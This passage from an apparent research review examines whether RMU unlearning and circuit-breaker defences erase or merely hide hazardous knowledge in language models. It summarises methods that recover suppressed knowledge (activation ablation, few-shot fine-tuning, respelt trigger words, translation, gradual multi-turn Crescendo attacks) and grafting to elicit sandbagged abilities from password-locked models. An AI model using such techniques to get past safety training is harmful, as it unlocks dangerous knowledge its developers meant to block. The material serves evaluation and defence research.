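But these methods only detect answers the model has computed, so a result near chance doesn't show whether training erased the facts or left them intact. The original Zephyr's answers become readable at around layer 19. RMU's noise appears by layer 7, so the layers that would normally retrieve and combine the relevant facts receive scrambled input and never produce the answer, even if every fact is still stored.

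With the logit lens, answers were much easier to read from the activations of the DPO model in the table than from those of the RMU model (48.2% against 31.8%), probably because the DPO model computes the answer and refuses only in the late layers. But after directional ablation, the RMU model scored higher. The logit lens result is evidence of where each method intervenes in the computation, but very weak evidence of how much knowledge remains.

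### Fine-tuning on other material

Researchers can also train the corruption away. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten passages from Li and colleagues' set of harmless biology text. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, while MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 passages, the model recovered completely.

A model that had lost the facts would have to relearn each one, and ten passages are far too short to contain the answers to 400 questions. But training on the passages pushes the model to stop corrupting biology text, because it can't predict the next word of a biology paper while its activations are corrupted. If one mechanism corrupts all biology text, a small adjustment that disables it for harmless papers should also disable it for hazardous questions.

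Five passages from the forget set reached 62.4%, about the same as ten harmless ones, but they are weaker evidence because they come from the hazardous material.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more training without teaching the answers. They divide the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess the other. For example, the year in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain says nothing about the year in which Pac-Man came out. The test has three steps:

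1. Train the model to unlearn all the facts in T and V.
2. Fine-tune it on T only.
3. Measure its accuracy on V.

T contains no information about V, so training on T can't restore V if unlearning erased the facts. If unlearning instead hid all the facts behind one mechanism, training on T should weaken that mechanism and bring V back.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. One dataset covered the years of twentieth-century events, another used MMLU subjects, and a third used 785 WMDP questions left after aggressive filtering for overlap. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's, both after the same fine-tuning. For RMU and the other methods they tested, this rate was at least 88% on all three datasets, as long as unlearning had kept most of the model's general ability. The released RMU version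 of Zephyr also regained most of its lost accuracy.

That figure slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% after fine-tuning and the unlearned one scores 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. But a model that guessed on every question would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance gives (62 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 82%. Most of the knowledge is still there by this measure, but more may have been lost than the headline figure suggests.

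On the dataset of years, accuracy on V stayed high after fine-tuning even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on the retain questions down to 25%. So the need to protect other abilities isn't what keeps RMU from erasing facts.

A fourth dataset shows that the test can detect removal. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model, and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two other methods, one that makes the forget text less likely and one that trains the model on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. The invented birth years also provide a control for leaks between T and V. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above chance.

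The test could mistake hidden facts for erased ones if a model hid each fact with a separate mechanism, because training on T wouldn't necessarily expose V. It also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as writing exploits. But both limits make the test more likely to miss hidden knowledge than to find knowledge that isn't there, so they don't weaken the positive result for RMU.

### Whether the tests supply the answers

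Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that several recovery tests may put new information into the model. Their clearest example is Łucki and colleagues' automated search for text to place before each question. The model's weights don't change in that test, but the added text can carry information.

By one estimate, a text of 100 tokens could in principle encode the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. Each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so together they take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the text can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

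To show that this might happen in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted. They then used that copy to guide a search for text to place before the questions. The text raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the search had used only seven questions.

This warning is fair but not conclusive about RMU. Although a text has room for 1,430 bits, a search over a handful of questions wouldn't necessarily put the right ones there. The added text may also have helped the small model make better use of what it already knew. A second search guided by a copy that hadn't seen the test would have helped separate these explanations. Still, the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues reached with added text is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it first appears.

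A similar objection applies to fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about invented authors it had never encountered, and its accuracy rose on held-out questions about other invented authors. The questions evidently shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess, so if training on one part of a benchmark improves accuracy on another, that doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge.

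The conclusion that RMU leaves much of the knowledge in place doesn't depend on the tests that are easiest to criticise on these grounds. The control with invented birthdays was designed to catch such patterns and found almost none. In the test with ten biology passages, the RMU model trained on ordinary prose, so it couldn't have learned the benchmark's patterns from multiple-choice questions. (Feng and colleagues describe the 62.4% result as coming from five examples of the retain set, but those five came from the forget set.) Directional ablation without the original model is the least affected, because it only deletes part of each activation.

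Their other objection, that nearly all these scores count only the most probable letter from A to D, is harder to answer. With the added text, the RMU model scored 53.9% by that measure but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. After fine-tuning, accuracy by letter also recovered, but accuracy based on the probability of the answer's full text recovered less, especially for NPO. A model could retain enough to recognise the right option without being able to explain it. For the result with added text, though, leftover corruption in longer replies may be the simpler explanation. The experiments on Zephyr establish that RMU preserves knowledge the model can use to answer multiple-choice questions, but they provide much less evidence on whether it can use that knowledge in a long answer.

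Later studies mostly agree that RMU hides knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered unlearned facts from models trained with RMU and several other methods, and for most models the recovery was greater on questions that required combining several facts. It interprets this as evidence that unlearning blocks direct recall but leaves the connections between facts mostly intact. *ST²U* (2026), by contrast, reports only limited recovery from an RMU model when the attacker had access to its internals. But that model had also lost a good deal of general ability, so the limited recovery may reflect broad damage rather than selective removal of dangerous knowledge.

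### Circuit-broken models with a known hidden ability

For RR, there is less evidence, and it is harder to interpret, because there may be no single direction to ablate.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied RR in models whose hidden ability was known in advance. They began with password-locked models, which answer multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly otherwise. Because the ability is certainly present, they could test whether a given method reaches it without the password.

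Their main method, grafting, resembles directional ablation but adds a step. After deleting the component along a direction v, it puts in a chosen amount t\*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v + t^{*} v$$

They set t\* to the average amount along v when the password is present. In the earlier example, ablation turned (7, 10) into (−0.32, 0.24). Grafting with t\* = 2.2 would add back (1.32, 1.76) and give exactly (1, 2), the original activation. In a real model, the right amount differs somewhat from prompt to prompt, so an average restores the original activation only approximately.

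Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the same models, ablation recovered between 6% and 101%. It recovered almost nothing on the 32-billion-parameter model, even though the ability was fully intact. This is the clearest demonstration that a failed ablation doesn't prove that the ability was removed.

Le and colleagues then applied RR on top of the password lock, training the model to reroute its activations when the password was absent. Grafting had recovered 99% of the lost accuracy before RR, but afterward it recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. More flexible edits, which applied one fixed transformation to whole activations, recovered at most 2%. One such edit restored no accuracy, even though it closely reproduced the unlocked activations and matched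 them almost perfectly along the direction that mattered for the password.

The ability was still there, although these failures would look like removal by the standard of the RMU experiments. With the password, the circuit-broken model scored within four points of its unlocked level. When Le and colleagues took out the RR adapter, the model went back to behaving like an ordinary password-locked model.

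The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RR leaves the original weights frozen, so removing the adapter would restore the earlier model whatever the adapter did. The accuracy with the password is better evidence, because it was measured with the adapter active. It shows that RR can block an ability in one context while leaving it usable in another. That fits the detector account, although the password gave RR an unusually clear signal for separating the two contexts, whereas ordinary circuit breakers have to tell harmful text from harmless text.

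Fixed edits defeat RMU but not RR, probably mainly because RR has trained layers above the point of the edit and its corruption has no common direction. Le and colleagues attribute the failure on RR to its rerouting being applied again on every pass through the model, so that later layers undo an earlier edit, but RMU's changed weights also act on every pass, and ablation still defeats them. Le and colleagues tested only edits that stay the same for every prompt, and they note that stronger attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

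The results also varied between circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues tried grafting on one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released with *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a benchmark of ways to draw out hidden abilities. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they scored only the most probable answer letter. But the model's text was often incoherent, with a coherence score of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password. When they counted only coherent answers, recovery was 35%. On the ordinary password-locked models from the same release, grafting restored both the answers and normal writing.

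So in that model, the knowledge needed to choose the right answer was easy to recover, but the corruption of longer text was much harder to cancel. That difficulty matters more for a defence meant to stop a model from writing out dangerous instructions.

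## Whether the trigger responds to words or to meaning

RMU leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so its protection depends on what triggers the corruption. The same is true of RR to the extent that it works by detection. Users could easily avoid a trigger tied to particular words, but one tied to what they want would be much harder to avoid and would rarely interfere with harmless questions.

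Suppose trainers wanted a model to forget how to bake bread. The trigger might respond to particular tokens, such as "yeast", wherever they appear. It might respond to the topic, so that any text about baking sets it off, whatever the wording. Or it might respond to intent, firing when someone wants to bake a loaf but not when someone with an allergy asks which breads contain wheat. Each possibility implies different results when the text changes. In the first three rows of the table, the user asks how to bake.

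| Text | Token trigger | Topic trigger | Intent trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase without the usual words ("the living ingredient that makes a loaf rise") | Stays off | Fires | Fires |
| Translation | Mostly stays off | Fires | Fires |
| Usual words split into unusual tokens ("ye ast") | Stays off | Fires | Fires |
| Harmless question on the topic ("Which yeast breads contain wheat?") | Fires | Fires | Stays off |
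| Same word in another topic ("Can yeast infect the skin?") | Fires | Stays off | Stays off |

A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't prove that the trigger fired, because the model may process the altered text poorly. A small model may handle Telugu badly, for example, so researchers need to run the original model on the same test for comparison.

If paraphrasing a question doesn't restore the model's accuracy, that is also weak evidence against a token trigger. RMU's noise affects every token after the one that triggers it, so one remaining trigger word is enough to disrupt the answer. If a question and its answer options contain ten trigger words, and a paraphrase removes each independently with 80% probability, it removes all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

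### Rewording and respelling questions for RMU

Łucki and colleagues first chatted with the RMU version of Zephyr. They paraphrased questions to avoid keywords and translated them into less common languages, but neither helped much. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the reply ended in gibberish. The same happened when they asked about viruses and pathogens.

The bacteria question is strong evidence against a trigger that responds to intent, since the user's purpose is plainly protective. RMU's training also gives little reason to expect such a trigger, because the training texts don't include pairs that differ only in what someone wants to do.

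Changing how words split into tokens worked better, but only when it targeted specific words. Łucki and colleagues first disrupted the text at regular intervals, using 13 kinds of disruption at six spacings. The model discussed hazardous subjects more readily, but its WMDP scores hardly changed. The researchers then used the model's activations to find the words that carried the noise, and disrupted how those words split into tokens.

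At one setting, this brought the RMU model's biology accuracy to within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr's. The perplexity of the original model's answers fell from about 2,370 to about 30. The recovery was incomplete, since 30 is still well over ten times the original's perplexity. But in a printed example, the model chose the right option and kept writing coherent text.

The altered questions kept the same words in the same order, so a trigger that depended only on meaning should have fired as before. Łucki and colleagues built these questions for Zephyr, but the questions also raised the accuracy of RMU's Mixtral model by up to 29%, so the two models seem to have learned similar triggers.

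The altered questions also drew more knowledge from the NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr, so the effect isn't specific to RMU's noise. Unusual tokenisation may weaken a model's recognition of hazardous text in general, whatever the model does after recognising it. The respellings were designed to disrupt the trigger, so the experiment shows that some respellings avoid it, but not that ordinary typing mistakes would.

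### Why early layers would produce this pattern

Łucki and colleagues tried respelling because earlier research suggests that the lower layers of a language model hold mostly surface information. In Zephyr, RMU's noise is present by the end of layer 7, so the trigger can use only what the model has computed by then.

A word split into unusual tokens is harder for the model to recognise, because attention has to combine them. If the model hasn't finished combining them by layer 7, the trigger doesn't fire. Later layers can still finish combining them and retrieve the relevant facts, which would explain how the model answers a question correctly about a word that didn't set off the trigger. Researchers could test this by measuring the layer at which a respelt word's activations start to resemble those of the normal spelling.

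The trigger seems to respond to more than a list of words. Everyday and technical terms for microbes both set it off, and paraphrases chosen to avoid keywords rarely escaped it. We'd expect this if the trigger responds to a direction in the activations that related words share. In an invented example, the trigger fires when a token's activation extends more than 0.5 along a "microbe" direction. "Pathogen" might measure 0.9, "bacteria" 0.7 and "germ" 0.6, while the fragments "bac", "ter" and "ia" might each measure 0.2. Replacing "bacteria" with "germ" would then still set off the trigger, but splitting it into those fragments would not.

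RMU's trigger therefore only partly matches the token and topic columns of the table. Like a topic trigger, it usually stays on when a prompt is paraphrased, but unusual tokenisation can turn it off, as expected of a token trigger. It can also act before a word is complete, since the noise in the "virulence" prompt began at "vir". RMU models also lose accuracy on unrelated questions that contain a hazardous term, so the surrounding topic evidently doesn't always keep the trigger off.

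### Rephrasing tests that use only inputs and outputs

Larger tests of rewording appear to give conflicting results for RMU. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that simple changes to a question can raise accuracy more than tenfold. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewording had almost no effect on RMU or RR.

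Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and LLMU, which trains the model to make the forget text less likely. They tried about 40 variations of each multiple-choice question on versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some variations reworded the question as a poem or conversation, translated it into one of 11 languages, or removed the jargon. Others placed solved examples from unrelated subjects before the question.

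The tenfold gains came from LLMU. Its Llama version rose from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP biology when the questions were translated into Hindi. RMU's best result on the same test was with Zephyr, whose score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3%, also in Hindi. But 29.3% is barely above chance and is the best of about 40 attempts. The original Zephyr scored 66.3% on the untranslated questions.

Even this doubling mostly reflects the scoring. Doshi and Stickland count a reply that doesn't choose an option as wrong, so a model that often writes gibberish can score far below 25%. They also report accuracy among the questions that the model did answer. From these two figures we can work out how often it answered, and what it would have scored if each missing answer had counted as a guess:

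| Zephyr with RMU, WMDP biology | Original wording | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, with missing answers counted as wrong | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| Share of questions answered | 37% | 91% |
| Accuracy, with missing answers counted as guesses | 30.3% | 31.5% |

Translation made the model answer far more often, but a smaller share of its answers were correct. Counting missing answers as guesses reduces the gain in accuracy from about 15 points to about one.

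Jang and colleagues used that second kind of scoring to compare eight methods, including RMU and RR, on WMDP biology with many of the same variations. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in a valid format, and about 40% of those were correct, close to the 37% and 39% in the table. The two studies therefore seem to have measured the same behaviour and scored it differently.

Jang and colleagues' test can detect a trigger that depends on wording, since it found one in a model trained with ELM. Placing unrelated text in another language before each question raised that model's accuracy to 57.3%, and probes could again recover the answers from its activations. No variation had a comparable effect on models trained with the other methods.

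RMU's stability has been interpreted as robust removal of knowledge, but a trigger that keeps firing would also explain it, and the experiments that cancelled the noise in Zephyr favour that explanation. Most of the variations also changed only the question, not the four answer options. The options in WMDP contain technical terms too, and the model reads them before it answers, so even a simple token trigger could keep firing when the question is changed.

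Translations did change the options, which may be why they gave the best biology results for Zephyr. Part of the remaining failure may come from Zephyr's limited Hindi, but Doshi and Stickland don't report the original model's score on the translated questions, which would help test this.

One of their results does suggest that context can weaken RMU's trigger. They trained a version of Llama to forget biology in general, using Wikipedia articles on biology as the forget set. When five solved jurisprudence questions preceded each biology question, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 42.4%. This recovery is modest compared with the original model's 69.6%, but the scoring of unanswered questions can't explain it, because accuracy was calculated only on the questions the model answered.

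### Whether unlearning depends on the form of the question

Studies of other unlearning methods have found a much stronger dependence on form. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to forget facts about famous people and then asked for the same facts in different formats. One of their methods, which teaches the model to refuse to answer questions, reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% for multiple-choice questions.

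Another method, which directly makes the forget text less likely, reduced the model's performance by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences but by 20% on multiple-choice questions. According to Ye and colleagues, the results differed because training had suppressed the tokens of the answer itself, such as a year, but not the letter that stands for it in a list of options.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* reports a similar pattern. In this 2026 evaluation, models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions with the same meaning. Forgetting was also stronger on true/false questions than on multiple-choice questions.

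RMU trains activations instead of particular answers, so it has no list of suppressed answer tokens to overfit to. Its trigger could still depend on the form of the input, and a benchmark of unlearning across languages gives some evidence that it does.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models new facts in one language, mostly about invented authors or people in short biographies. They then made the models unlearn those facts in the same language and tested them in 173 other combinations of language and script. To measure what remained, they compared the unlearned model with the model before unlearning and with one that had never learned the facts:

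$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never learned}}}{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{never learned}}}$$

Here p is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If p is 0.8 before unlearning, 0.45 afterwards and 0.1 for a model that never learned the facts, then R is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, so half of the access remains. The table gives the percentage removed, which is 50 in this example. Values above 100 mean that the correct answer became less likely than in a model that never learned the facts.

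| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |

RMU transferred worst when both the question and the answer changed language. It removed at least 90% of the model's access to the targeted knowledge in only 18% of the other languages, and in the worst one about three-quarters of that access remained.

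The 91.1% may not show that RMU's trigger follows meaning across languages. Skow and colleagues measure the probability of an answer by feeding the correct answer to the model token by token. When only the question changes language, the model still receives the answer in the language used for unlearning, and those tokens could set off the corruption on their own. When the answer changes language too, removal drops to 63.5%. A trigger tied to tokens would produce such a drop, but the removal that remains would still need explaining. Names that stay the same in translation might account for some of it.

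The last column is also based on small numbers. Learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average in that language, but by only 0.09 when the question and answer were both in another language. When the gain is that small, even a small absolute change in it is a large percentage.

Skow and colleagues give a cleaner example using Hindi written in both the Latin alphabet and its native script. They had a model unlearn facts using questions in the Latin alphabet and answers in the native script. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was in the native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The language, meaning and answer were the same, so the question's script must have made the difference. They conclude that the methods they tested suppress particular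 ways of asking for a fact rather than the fact itself.

Even within English, phrasing affected how accessible an answer remained after unlearning. The model gave one author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me", compared with 0.621 for a question with nearly the same content words. Across all three model families, the answer remained most accessible when the paraphrase changed a modal verb.

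These results differ considerably from RMU's resistance to rewording on WMDP, probably because the training sets differ. The virology papers in RMU's forget set are so unlike the Wikipedia articles in its retain set that a trigger can use many broad features and still fire after a paraphrase. In a benchmark of invented authors, the facts to forget and the facts to keep have the same format and concern the same kinds of people, so the trigger has to use narrower details, such as a name in a particular script, which are easier to lose when the question changes. If this is right, the breadth of RMU's trigger depends on the contrast between the forget set and the retain set.

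### Words and concepts in RR

RR trains on conversations and acts on deeper layers, so its trigger could respond to more than surface features. The online discussion of *breaking circuit breakers* includes some evidence that the trigger responds to words and some that it responds to meaning.

tbenthompson, who took part in that investigation, argued that RR had shifted Llama-3-8B towards reacting to specific words like "illegal" instead of judging the whole request. Someone who was ill with Covid and asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law" received a refusal. So did someone who merely mentioned having a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns and explosives. The original Llama had replied to that message with sympathy.

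Another participant replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation. The RR model also refused to explain how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", a request with no obviously forbidden word, and refused French translations of harmful requests. The participant conceded that these might be easy cases, but thought they showed RR was much more than a simple text-matching rule.

Neither set of examples isolates the effect of RR. The original Llama would probably have declined the question about the boss too, and perhaps the French requests. The message about the neighbour is more informative because the two models responded differently. But the RR model answered it with a fluent refusal rather than gibberish, so it is direct evidence of what changed the model's refusals and only indirect evidence of what triggers the corruption.

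The wrongful refusals fit a trigger based on concepts at least as well as one based on words. In another example from tbenthompson, a user asked for websites with free ebooks. The original model suggested Project Gutenberg, which offers out-of-copyright books, but the RR model refused, so it wasn't responding to the user's intent. "Free" and "ebook" aren't alarming words, though together they may suggest piracy.

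### The same reply in different conversations

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied how the meaning of a whole conversation affects RR. They used Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually builds on the model's answers towards a harmful request. They chose ten harmful objectives that both the original Llama-3-8B and its RR version refused when asked directly.

Another language model then carried out 20 automated attacks per objective against each model, each up to ten turns long. A third model judged 54.2% of the attacks on the RR model successful, only slightly fewer than on the original. Zou and colleagues reported an average success rate of 3.8% for RR, mostly on single-message attacks. The two figures come from different requests and judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge didn't always agree with their own definition of success. For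 closer analysis, they carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each one worked.

To see how the models represented the resulting replies, they trained probes on RR's own data. They took 2,400 conversations from each of the circuit breaker and retain sets, and recorded the activations of every reply token at the last layer of the original model and layer 20 of the RR model. The probes were small neural networks that learned to tell from these activations which set a token came from. On held-out tokens, their accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the RR model.

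They then applied the probes to the final, harmful reply in each of the five conversations, keeping the reply the same but varying how much of the conversation came before it, from only the last turn to the full history. As they included more turns, the probes classified a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused most of the drop. With the full history, most of the reply looked benign in both models. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same thing, the activations moved back towards those of the harmful training examples.

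This is hard to explain if the trigger depends only on tokens. The reply contained the same tokens each time, so such a trigger should have responded the same way each time. A longer history also tends to contain more words about the harmful subject, which would give a token trigger more chances to fire.

The model represented the reply differently after a long conversation than after a direct request, even though the content was no less dangerous. RR's trigger therefore also can't rely on a fixed internal sign of harmful output that appears in every context, which the strongest version of the interruption account requires.

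The effect of the earlier text also seems to depend on its content, not on whether the model wrote it or agreed to each step. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. The probes gave nearly identical results, and the attack generally still worked.

### What near-perfect probes can show

A probe can use any difference between its two training sets, so an accuracy of 0.999 doesn't prove that the model has a clear representation of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, one probe scored 99.5% on requests from the datasets it had trained on, but it recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases, without using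 the model's activations, also scored above 95% on most of the familiar datasets.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, producing requests such as "How to make a bread". A probe that had recognised 99.3% of the original HarmBench requests as harmful classified only 21.0% of the innocent versions as harmless. That figure rose to 98.0% when another model reworded the innocent versions. The probe had relied largely on how people phrase harmful requests. They also found that probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests containing alarming words.

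Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes could have the same weakness. RR's circuit breaker set and retain set differ in style as well as in harmfulness, and the held-out tokens came from the same two sets. The paper describes a random split of tokens, so tokens from one reply may have appeared in both training and testing, which would make the test even easier. The probes may have classified the final reply of a gradual attack as benign because such an attack resembles the ordinary conversations in the retain set. For the original Llama, then, the result may reflect how the probes were trained more than how the model represents harm.

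In the RR model, a probe at layer 20, where RR's loss applies, can succeed by detecting whether the activations have left their original direction. If it classifies a reply as benign, the most likely explanation is that the defence's rerouting didn't happen. The model also wrote these replies in fluent English, which supports this explanation.

RR and the probes were trained on the same two datasets, so RR's trigger may have picked up the same differences in style. An experiment could test this by placing an equally long conversation about an unrelated, harmless subject before the same harmful reply. If the activations still looked benign, RR would be responding to the form of an ordinary conversation. If they looked harmful again, the gradual approach to the subject would be keeping the trigger from firing.

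## Harmful text produced before corruption takes hold

A trigger that responds to the right material can still respond too late. If a word in the request sets off the corruption, it can start before the reply begins, as in RMU's "virulence" question, where it started at "vir". If the trigger depends on the reply, the model first has to write, or be about to write, something recognisably harmful. A reply that begins "Take 500 grams of" could be a bread recipe or instructions for making something dangerous, so a trigger that fired on those words would also corrupt harmless recipes. Usable harmful content produced before the corruption takes hold is called leakage.

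### A reply that starts well and falls apart

When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr how to protect oneself from bacteria, the reply began with sound advice to wash one's hands with soap and water for at least 20 seconds, especially before eating or preparing food and after using the bathroom. These first 27 words contain no mistakes. The reply then made a grammatical error ("If you don cannot wash") and misspelled "sanitizer" as "sananitizer". The second item on the list read "Some parts of your journey (yourself) are allowed to walk away". Soon the reply was little more than numbers and the word "fixed".

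This is odd if RMU's noise works like a step function, because the word "bacteria" in the question should have put the noise at full strength from the first word of the reply. Łucki and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a mildly dangerous concept in the question adds a little noise, the model's answer brings in more dangerous concepts, and these add more noise. If the noise grew by a tenth with every token, it would double in about 7 tokens and be ten times as strong after about 24, so the reply would start well and then quickly collapse.

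They proposed the loop as a hypothesis but didn't test it. The reply fits this hypothesis only loosely, because the text moves from bacteria to soap and food, which are hardly more dangerous. The noise may instead have stayed mild while ordinary errors accumulated, since every garbled word makes the next one harder to predict.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could feed the RMU model the original Zephyr's answer to the same question and measure the noise at each token. If the noise rose even on this clean text, that would support the feedback loop. If it stayed level and the model could continue sensibly from any point, accumulated errors would be the better explanation. Attempts to fix RMU replies by supplying part of a correct answer have failed, but this doesn't settle the question, because Łucki and colleagues describe those attempts for potentially malicious prompts, where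 the noise may have been strong from the start.

### A toy model of the delay

Suppose that each harmful token independently sets off corruption with probability p, and that nothing else does. The first n harmful tokens all get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of harmful tokens before the one that sets off the corruption:

$$\sum_{n \ge 1} (1-p)^n = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

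This is 19 for p = 0.05 and 99 for p = 0.01. Both values of p are invented for illustration.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset that helps translate these numbers into lengths of text. The dataset contains about 12,700 harmful replies to harmful requests, averaging 416 words, with a label for each word. Harmful words make up 32.8% of the text and are spread fairly evenly through it. At that density, and counting each token as one word, a reply would reach 19 harmful words after about 58 words and 99 after about 300, which is nearly three-quarters of an average reply. The labels are crude because they count every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

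Tokens in the same conversation aren't independent, so using an average p in the formula can greatly understate leakage. Suppose p is 0.09 in half of all conversations and 0.01 in the other half. The average p is 0.05, which gives an expected 19 leaked tokens. But the expected number is about 10 in the first group and 99 in the second, or 55 overall, so the formula understates the average and understates the worst conversations by far more. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences in RR: they found that the same harmful reply looked more benign in the model's internal representations after a gradual conversation.

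Assuming a constant p, the chance of corruption at each token, can also overestimate the amount of harmful text, because evidence of harm builds up within a reply. If p starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 with every harmful token, the expected number of harmful tokens before corruption falls from 99 to about 11. A feedback loop like the one proposed for RMU would raise p in this way. For misuse, the variation in p between conversations probably matters more, because attackers look for conversations in which p is low.

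### How much text a harm needs

Whether a delay before corruption matters depends on what the attacker wants. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and actionable to count, whereas with harassment the text itself may be enough. A threatening sentence produced before the corruption can still do harm, even if the rest of the output is gibberish.

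Harmful information also varies in length. "What makes bread rise?" has a one-word answer, but a recipe that a beginner could follow takes a few hundred words. The toy model gives these chances that all the harmful tokens get out before corruption starts:

| Harmful tokens needed | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 5% |

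A mechanism that depends on the reply therefore gives almost no protection to short facts, even when it works well on long procedures. A multiple-choice letter is the extreme case because it is only one token long, so only corruption that starts in the question can reliably spoil it. RMU's near-chance WMDP scores show that its corruption starts early enough on those questions. In one circuit-broken model, by contrast, grafting recovered the answer letters much more easily than coherent text.

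Cutting off a long procedure doesn't always make it useless either. A bread recipe that breaks down after the list of ingredients and quantities would still help an experienced baker.

### Where corruption begins in RR

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of where RR's corruption begins across a large set of replies. The direct evidence is five examples from Zou and colleagues, each pairing a model with a supplied harmful opening, with plots of how the activations changed. In four of them, covering both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the activations changed sharply while the model was still reading the opening. In the fifth, the Mistral example with an obscured word, they changed only after the model had started to write. There, the activations shifted only slightly in direction, and the clearest sign of change was a large increase in their length in the later layers.

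Zou and colleagues call this late onset "a common scenario" under attack. They say the model starts writing harmful content but switches to meaningless output before it reveals any harmful knowledge. They don't report how often this happens or how much text the model writes before the switch. The plots show when the activations change, which may not be when the text stops making sense.

RR's resistance to prefilling sets a rough upper limit on the delay. In most of the prefilling tests, the reply must have broken down or turned into a refusal before it contained enough for HarmBench's classifier to label it harmful. That amount depends on the classifier.

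External monitors, which check a reply as it appears and stop it if they detect harm, give a better idea of how much text is needed to recognize harmful content. The monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues trained needed the first 18% of a reply on average, which is about 75 words for an average harmful reply in their dataset. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

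An operator can set how many harmful tokens this monitor must detect before it stops a reply. As the researchers raised that number, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies it caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A built-in trigger presumably has a similar trade-off, since firing on weaker evidence lets less harmful text through but disrupts more harmless text.

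Monitors take longer to detect harder cases. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor whose first alarm, in about 86% of cases, fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. In a more complex test, it detected only about two-thirds of the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. These figures don't measure how quickly RR acts, but it could well be faster than either monitor because its loss covers every token of the harmful examples, including any request.

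### How judges score a reply that breaks down

Attack success rates can't replace measuring when corruption begins, because they depend on how the judge treats a reply that starts out harmful and then turns to gibberish. The simplest judges search for refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success for the attacker. Pure gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so this method makes a circuit breaker look less effective than it is.

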